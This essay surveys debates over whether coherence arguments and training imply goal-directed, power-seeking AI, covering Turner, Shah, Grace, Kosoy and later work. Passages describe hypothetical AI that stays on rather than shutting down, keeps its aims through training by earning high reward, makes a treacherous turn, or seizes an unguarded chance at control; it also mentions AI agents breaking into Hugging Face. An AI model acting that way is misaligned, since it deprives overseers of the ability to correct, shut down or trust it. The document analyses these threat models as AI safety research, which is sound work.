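Alex Turner's work on power-seeking provides one additional premise that would connect maximization with danger. Turner assigned rewards to states at random and asked what the best policy would be for an agent that cares about the distant future. For most reward functions, the best policy steers toward parts of the future that leave the agent more final states to choose from. Suppose switching off leads to one final state, while staying on lets the agent pick any of three others. If each of the four is equally likely to have the highest reward, staying on is best in three cases out of four.

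Turner acknowledges that twitching or doing nothing is the best policy for some reward functions, but he shows that this isn't true of most. Applying his result to AI requires the further premise that an AI's reward function will be typical. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) makes a similar assumption by drawing an agent's utility function at random, with swapping the utilities of any two outcomes leaving the function equally likely. But engineers don't draw reward functions at random. Turner recognized this, though he thought the work still revealed a lot about the pressures that optimization creates. The count of reward functions favoring each choice also depends on how finely one divides up the outcomes. If switching off at three different times counts as three final states, neither choice has an advantage in the example.

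### Two posts from 2026

In April 2026, *Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima* challenged a different part of the coherence argument. Leonard Savage's 1954 theory of choice derives both an agent's probabilities and its utilities from its preferences, whereas the VNM theorem takes the probabilities as given. Savage's axioms require infinitely many possible states of the world, each with probability zero. The post, based on joint work with Jingni Yang, proves that an agent obeying these axioms can be indifferent between two options even though one is never worse than the other and is better in every state of some event with positive probability.

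The proof relies on an oddity of infinite sets. If probabilities only have to add up over finitely many pieces, an event with probability one half can split into an endless list of pieces that each have probability zero. Suppose the outcome improves by 1 unit of utility on the first piece, 1/2 on the second, 1/3 on the third, and so on. The first 99 pieces together have probability zero, so they add nothing to expected utility. On the rest, the improvement is at most 1/100, so the expected gain is at most 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005. Leaving out more pieces makes this limit as small as we like, so the expected gain must be zero, even though the outcome is better in every state of the event.

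This matters for the claim that maximizing expected utility protects an agent from dominated strategies. *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) had already disputed the converse, that agents who don't maximize expected utility are liable to follow such strategies. But the new result has little bearing on real AI systems, because they have finite memories. *Savage Without Monotonicity* (2026) lists several assumptions that block the construction, including countable additivity, the standard assumption that the probabilities of separate events add up even over an infinite list. The gap shown by the April post's theorem is separate from the one Shah found, though the post describes the theorem as widening his. Shah could grant that expected utility maximizers never choose dominated strategies and still deny that they must have goals.

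A forum post in May 2026 used the policy-matching utility function to design a useful agent. The design starts with a trading program whose only goal is profit. A second program scores 1 for copying the first whenever the first would do something legal, and 1 for making no trades whenever the first would break the law. The second program maximizes a utility function, earns money, and obeys the law. The post adds no new theorem, but it answers the complaint that Shah's examples are useless machines. It doesn't show that the second program is safe. People could predict much of that program's behavior by assuming that it wants to make money legally, so it is probably goal-directed by Shah's criterion. If the first program would legally prevent people from switching it off, the second would too.

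### What coherence arguments were for

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, reviewed Shah's post and accepted the proof, but thought he had misread the people he was arguing against. In her view, Yudkowsky claimed only that a goal-directed agent must maximize expected utility, which makes expected utility maximization the right mathematical model for such agents. Kosoy added that even this claim has little content without further restrictions on the utility function, and that researchers should look for better assumptions.

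Shah replied that people disagreed about whether Yudkowsky's writings contained the stronger claim, but that readers came away believing it, and that he would have found the correction extremely useful two years earlier. He later noted that one of Yudkowsky's talks does mention that the AI is programmed to have "objects of concern." This introduces the assumption of goals, and a listener could easily miss it. Kosoy may well be right about what Yudkowsky meant, but Shah set out to show only that the coherence argument does not establish that intelligence implies goals, and that holds on Kosoy's reading too.

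### Coherence as a force

Grace accepted in 2021 that a coherent agent could logically do anything. She thought the more important question was whether pressure toward coherence makes some kinds of behavior more likely. An observer may find a utility function that fits what an agent does, but if the agent's actual preferences conflict, it still has a reason to change. She compared two couples in parked cars. One couple is happy to stay there, while the other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but the couple with the conflict will probably settle it and drive off.

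Grace also imagines an assistant that signs its user up for a gym at $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, and then saves $1 by agreeing to use the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays a dollar more than at the start and can't attend the morning classes. The assistant could be described as liking this sequence of deals, but if it wants its user to have both money and a good membership, it has a reason to weigh the two more consistently. The people who build or use it have a similar reason to fix it, and more consistent competitors may replace it.

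Grace expects such changes to make agents more goal-directed. An agent that sometimes values a red ball at 10 blue balls and sometimes at 15 will more likely settle on about 12 than develop a taste for one exact sequence of trades. It will then pursue what it wants more effectively, because it no longer wastes balls on trades that undo each other. Grace doesn't claim that advanced AI will therefore have goals. She doesn't know how strong the force is, and points out that hundreds of thousands of years have not made humans coherent. The force may also not act on some things at all. According to AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, the arguments apply only to creatures with preferences that their own choices might thwart.

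Ngo replied that nobody knows what it means for a real agent to be coherent in this sense. Grace relied on preferences inside the agent, but she explained them as the agent's tendency to favor some outcomes, which is a fact about its behavior. Ngo compared utility to the health points of a character in a computer game, who dies when they reach zero. Health points are related to health and might help doctors decide whom to treat first, but they would be a poor guide to designing an artificial liver. Ngo's objection is a serious problem for anyone who wants to design an AI around its utility function. It weakens the gym example less, because people can see the waste from the user's side without knowing what the assistant prefers.

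Shah did not dispute Grace's argument for an agent that already cares about fairly simple things. In their exchange, Grace distinguished weak goals from strong ones and said she had taken coherence arguments to explain only how an agent moves from weak goals to strong ones. She suggested replacing "imply" with "entail" in Shah's title, because in ordinary speech "imply" can mean "make more likely," while he meant strict logical implication. Shah agreed that coherence could strengthen weak goals, though he too was unsure how strongly. He still thought the idea that an intelligent system must have even weak goals was poorly supported. He found it plausible that a superintelligent expert system, a program that answers questions from stored knowledge and rules, would not care about anything, and he considered it questionable at best whether the language model GPT-3 did.

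## Whether the AI systems people build will be goal-directed

Shah expected people to build goal-directed systems unless they tried to find an alternative. In his post of 5 January 2019, he went through the reasons and gave a reservation about each.

### Reasons to expect goals

The simplest reason to expect goal-directed AI is that people have goals and want AI to help achieve them. Shah replied that this only requires the person and the AI together to pursue a goal. A person could decide each morning what needs doing, and the AI could plan only as far as that evening. The AI would then have no long-term goal of its own, though Shah did not consider this safe, because very powerful optimization over a single day could still do great harm. He also acknowledged that if the AI is much more intelligent than the person, it is probably best to let it make nearly all the decisions, and then the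 AI itself will look goal-directed.

Competition pushes in the same direction. One commenter gave the example of robot weapons, where armed forces have been moving from requiring a human to order each attack to having a human watch and be able to step in. Operators of some missile defenses have only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan, which may not be enough time for a real decision.

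A second reason is that pursuing a goal can lead an AI to solutions nobody had thought of. Shah's example is move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that astonished professional players. He thought this was a good argument because researchers knew few other ways to exceed human performance, but he suggested looking for some. An AI might learn how people reason and then reason for longer than any person could, or it might stay uncertain about the goal and ask whenever its options differ widely. A reply in the comments added that AlphaGo's search makes it goal-directed, and that its trained network, without any search, would beat an ordinary player. But in the later version, AlphaGo Zero, the network learned its moves from games played with search, so its skill still came partly from goal-directed behavior.

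The third reason is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and learns to choose the actions with the highest expected total:

E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and so on. γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37 percent as much as an immediate one. The sum has no end, so the formula describes an agent with a long-term goal. In 2019, Shah guessed that reinforcement learning was the most likely route to AI that outperforms humans.

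The agents of that time did not fit the formula. They mostly repeated behavior that had worked before and coped badly with unfamiliar situations. Shah therefore saw no reason to expect a treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to stop doing so, because nothing in their training would have taught them the new behavior. Training also came in separate episodes, so he expected an agent to pursue reward only until the episode ended. Training an AI chief executive this way would require letting it run companies repeatedly, for years at a time. Shah doubted that training on shorter periods would prepare it for the whole job, so he concluded that it would probably require another method, which might not produce goals at all.

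In the comments, one reader doubted that episodes would limit what an agent cares about, since an agent that has learned to want something because it brings reward may go on wanting it after the episode ends. The reply was that an agent which spent the episode making money for later would earn less reward, so training would select against it. This argument holds only if caring about the future reduces the agent's reward now. An agent that realizes it can keep its aims through training by earning high reward would score as well as one that cares about nothing beyond the episode.

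Shah gave less weight to the two remaining reasons. One is that humans, and perhaps other animals, are the only generally intelligent agents we know of, and they seem to have goals. He called this a correlation with a sample size of one, or somewhat more if octopuses count, since their brains evolved separately from ours. Evolution produced all of these agents, so the evidence made him warier of using evolutionary search to create AI, but not much more confident that every good AI must have goals.

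The other reason is that a goal makes an AI easier to predict. Someone who plays Magnus Carlsen at chess can predict that he will win without knowing which moves he will make. Shah found this a strange reason to build a goal-directed AI if the predictable result is a catastrophe. He also expected people to know enough about any system they had built to predict its behavior better than they could from its goal alone.

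He may have been too quick here. A commenter pointed out that people might trust an AI with explicit values they can check more than one controlled by a distant stranger. Groups that don't trust each other could jointly build an AI to serve an agreed mixture of their values, and anyone who couldn't verify the agreement in some other way would be at a disadvantage. Predictability has some value to these groups even if it doesn't make the AI's goal a good one.

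### Policies too large to build

A researcher who had co-written an earlier paper containing the policy-matching utility function made another argument under the coherence post. Most policies have no pattern. An agent that receives one yes-or-no observation at each step has 2³⁰⁰ possible histories after 300 steps, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Nobody could store a separate random action for each history. Any agent that people can build must therefore have a policy with some compact description, and the researcher thought this favors agents that are coherent in the ordinary sense.

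Shah answered that one can certainly build a robot that twitches at random. He accepted the broader point insofar as it restated the argument from economic efficiency. The researcher was making a stronger claim, that real general intelligence requires goals, given the physical limits of the world.

The size of the table rules out only Shah's third example, the agent with a randomly chosen action for every history, because the other two can be written in a few lines of code. Inferring goals from compactness requires two more assumptions, that the agent does well at a great many different tasks and that the shortest way to do well at them all is to work out what would achieve each one. This is plausible, but it concerns which programs are good at tasks, and the theorems about rational choice don't support it.

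### What people might build instead

Shah devoted most of his last post to alternatives to goal-directed AI. The first was a "goal-conditioned policy with common sense." A person tells the AI in ordinary language what to do, and the AI interprets the order as a sensible human would. If its owner wants to give it a new order while it is fetching coffee, it doesn't resist, because it understands that people don't want it to resist. The aim was to avoid an AI that defends its current goal against the people who set it. Shah thought such an AI might learn human norms, which are probably much easier to infer than human values, since most people pick them up very accurately.

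His second suggestion was corrigible AI, which accepts correction from people and helps them keep control, so that a mistake in its design needn't be permanent. He deferred to Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, for the details. The third was Comprehensive AI Services, Eric Drexler's picture of many limited services that solve hard problems together. One service might spend an hour making a long-term plan. Another would work on the next step for an hour and leave instructions for the service after it. Each might have a goal for its hour, but none would optimize over the long term.

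One can describe each of these as pursuing a single goal. The first could have the goal of following orders without doing anything people would reliably judge crazy, and the services could be maximizing their total reward over all time. Shah did not want those versions, because they raise the old question of what happens if the goal is slightly wrong. He hoped that good behavior could be built into how a system reasons, with no separate goal to get wrong, though he did not claim to know how.

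But by his own criterion, a system is goal-directed toward following orders without doing anything crazy if that description correctly predicts what it does in new situations, whatever its designers intended. Its common sense could also be slightly wrong. The hope has to be that such errors are milder, because a system that misreads one norm can still stop when someone tells it to.

Shah's post on what humans will build gives another example, imitation learning, in which an AI learns to act as a person would. A commenter objected that an AI can't predict what a goal-directed person would do in a new situation unless it does the same sort of reasoning, which would make it goal-directed too. Shah replied that people aren't entirely goal-directed and that the imitator's goals belong to someone else. Another commenter noted that greater abilities make a person better at achieving their own aims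 but should only make an imitator better at copying the original person, a difference that matters for safety.

The kind of imitation also matters. A network that stops learning after training will probably keep pursuing the person's old goal when the person takes up a new one. Shah had in mind a system that keeps learning and accounts for its own uncertainty. If it came across a resource it had never seen a person handle, it would look for evidence of what the person would do. Imitation learning at the time would instead extrapolate, and Shah said it might take the resource, leave it alone, or burn it so that nobody could have it.

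Christiano's idea of approval-directed agents had strongly influenced Shah. Such an agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate each possible action after long consideration, and takes the one with the highest estimated rating. Unlike a simple imitator, it could take an action the overseer would never have thought of. However, a powerful search for high ratings may also find actions that exploit mistakes in the estimate or in the overseer's judgment. A person considers fewer and more ordinary options, so an AI that copies the person is less likely to find such actions.

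Readers proposed systems that only answer questions. One was an oracle that never considers the effects of its answers, so it couldn't set out to deceive anyone, because deception requires predicting how the listener will react. Another was a program that proves or disproves statements by logic. Shah agreed that such a program has no goals, but if someone asks it which action would maximize some quantity and then takes that action, the resulting behavior is goal-directed. The danger can therefore come from how people use a system as well as from how it works.

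### Wei Dai's objections

Wei Dai was about equally pessimistic about systems with goals and systems without them, and gave three advantages of the former:

- Researchers already have a body of theory about goal-directed agents, which might one day let them reason rigorously about safety. It wasn't clear that a theory of corrigibility was even possible.
- Goal-directed agents are efficient by nature. Any alternative has to be both efficient and safe, and competition may push it toward becoming a goal-directed agent anyway.
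- The alternatives mostly keep a human in charge, and humans can be manipulated, fail to cooperate, hide their motives, or gradually lose their values.

Shah mostly agreed with all three but was more optimistic. On the first, he expected an informal solution to be good enough and doubted there was time for a formal one. Wei Dai replied that theory also makes informal thinking less confused, and that it was hard to understand how corrigible agents relate to goal-directed ones. Shah strongly agreed and called this the biggest downside of trying to build AI without goals.

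Shah said that a system with some chance of causing a catastrophe is less economically efficient than it looks. If the danger is real, he hoped to convince everyone involved of it, and then alternatives would not need to be as efficient to compete. He acknowledged that people might underestimate the danger or be caught in a race. Even a company that believed the warning could still find the system worth building, because it would keep most of the profit while everyone shared the harm from a catastrophe.

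As for human failings, Shah pointed out that a goal also has to come from humans, so it could have the same defects. Wei Dai replied that it could come from idealized humans, meaning people as they would be if they could think under much better conditions. Shah suggested that real people could choose to defer to these idealized ones, but Wei Dai worried that someone might corrupt the real people before they did. Shah conceded that a goal-directed AI could solve this problem and that it wasn't clear an AI without goals could. That solution works only if people can specify the goal correctly, which Shah had already come to doubt.

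### Shah's change of view

Vanessa Kosoy, reviewing the coherence post, took Shah to believe that the best way to make AI safe is to avoid goals altogether. Shah replied that he certainly didn't believe this now, and that he might have when he wrote the sequence, though he didn't think so. He saw a good chance that people would build goal-directed AI, because the AI community seemed very focused on it and it was not obvious how to build useful AI without goals. He therefore thought researchers should work on making goal-directed systems safe while also looking for systems without goals.

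He had also changed his mind about deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks by reward. In 2018 he had not expected it to lead to generally intelligent AI. He now thought this more likely, which had "updated me towards powerful AI systems being goal-directed." At first he added that such training did not clearly lead to goals. Later in the exchange he called strongly goal-directed systems a likely result, though not beyond reasonable doubt.

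Kosoy doubted that an AI could be competitive if its user had to do much of the planning. Shah thought that people could choose how often to instruct an AI, from every minute to only once, depending on the competition they faced. He added that laws could reduce that competition, and gave Google Maps as an example of a program that plans without seeking power. Kosoy replied that Google Maps works within a fixed model of the world, whereas a generally intelligent system builds its own and would discover that resources and survival are useful. Kosoy also argued that people who can't understand an AI's plan merely carry it out on the AI's behalf, while people who can understand it might as well let the AI carry it out.

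The last step is weaker than it looks. A person who understands a plan can refuse it, and that refusal is valuable no matter who would have carried out the plan. But checking plans takes time, and people are under the most pressure to skip it when they are in a race.

Shah's change of view did not affect his original argument. He told another commenter that he was "already on board" with the conclusion if someone supplied an extra reason, such as that people will want goal-directed agents or that training on many tasks will hit upon a core of general intelligence. The construction in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* showed only that some such reason is necessary.

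### Whether training supplies the missing premise

In 2026, a commenter on that post argued that Shah's objection missed the point. Reinforcement learning grades an AI on later outcomes, so strategies that go in circles, such as paying to trade fruit in a loop as in the money pump, get worse grades and disappear. One can imagine an AI that enormously prefers histories full of circular trades, but training would "crush out" any such preference. The commenter gave AI agents' break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as an example of where training leads in practice.

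One respondent divided the argument for danger into two parts. The first is that the agent cares about outcomes, for a reason the argument still has to supply. The second is that a highly competent agent that cares about outcomes will seek things like resources and survival. Shah's point was that the second part isn't enough on its own. The appeal to reinforcement learning is a perfectly good way to supply the reason missing from the first, and the respondent noted that companies already train models on tasks where a computer can check the result. The respondent strongly expected powerful AI to care almost exclusively about outcomes, but knew of no proof, and thought this gap left an important opening for people trying to make AI safe.

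The original comment makes the premise about outcomes much easier to believe than it was in 2019, when Shah was describing agents that mostly replayed old behavior, but the reply explains the logic better. Training removes only the preferences that reduce reward. A delivery robot that loses points for every lawn it crosses learns to care about its route as well as its destination, and a grader that penalizes lying would teach a preference about how a result comes about. Graders that score only the final answer give developers no such way to shape what an AI cares about.

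Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, names three arguments for expecting ruthless AI that cares only about consequences: "the external competition argument," "the internal competition argument" and "the training argument." He thinks all three point in the right direction. The first name fits Wei Dai's worry about rivals, and the third fits the 2026 comment. A reader made an argument like the second in the early discussion of Shah's post, suggesting that if an AI is partly goal-directed, that part will tend to purge the rest. Shah thought this seemed right but said a proof would need assumptions about what the rest was like. People worried about AI disagree on how much such arguments show. *Foom & Doom 2* gives preferences about consequences as one of three apparent reasons its writer is less pessimistic than Eliezer Yudkowsky.

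The scope of a goal also matters, as game-playing programs illustrate. A reader observed that chess programs had become superhuman without trying to shut down other programs on the computer to free up memory. Another reader imagined how a chess program might shut them down by accident. If its search filled the memory, the operating system might close other programs, which would give the search more room. Training would then reinforce whatever had led to the better result. The program would gain resources without knowing that other programs exist, and an observer who predicted its behavior from the goal of winning at chess would probably not foresee this.

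### Measuring goals in language models

In their 2025 paper, *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Shah and colleagues applied their measure to models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The tasks involved gathering information, thinking hard and carrying out a plan, and the researchers estimated each model's abilities from smaller subtasks. A model that measures carefully when that is its only job, but guesses when measuring is one step among many, would therefore score low on goal-directedness.

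Most of the models were not fully goal-directed by this measure. Each model's score was fairly consistent from task to task, and urging a model to try harder made only a moderate difference. The score also differed from task performance, so a capable model did not necessarily score high. Newer models have since overtaken the ones tested. The results also concern goals that a user gave the model for a single task, a case that Shah at first declined to call goal-directed. A model could score perfectly and have no goal once the task was over, or score badly because it was pursuing a different goal.

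*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a forum post from December 2025, deals with the aims a model might have of its own. It treats training as a process that strengthens whatever patterns of thought lead to well-rewarded behavior. An AI would behave well in training if it wanted reward for its own sake, if it wanted long-term power and saw good behavior as the way to get it, or if it had a mix of narrower motives that happened to add up to the right actions. Shah's criterion separates these AIs only in situations that training didn't cover. In such a situation, the power-seeking AI might take an unguarded chance to gain control while the AI with narrower motives might do nothing in particular, even though their training records could be identical.
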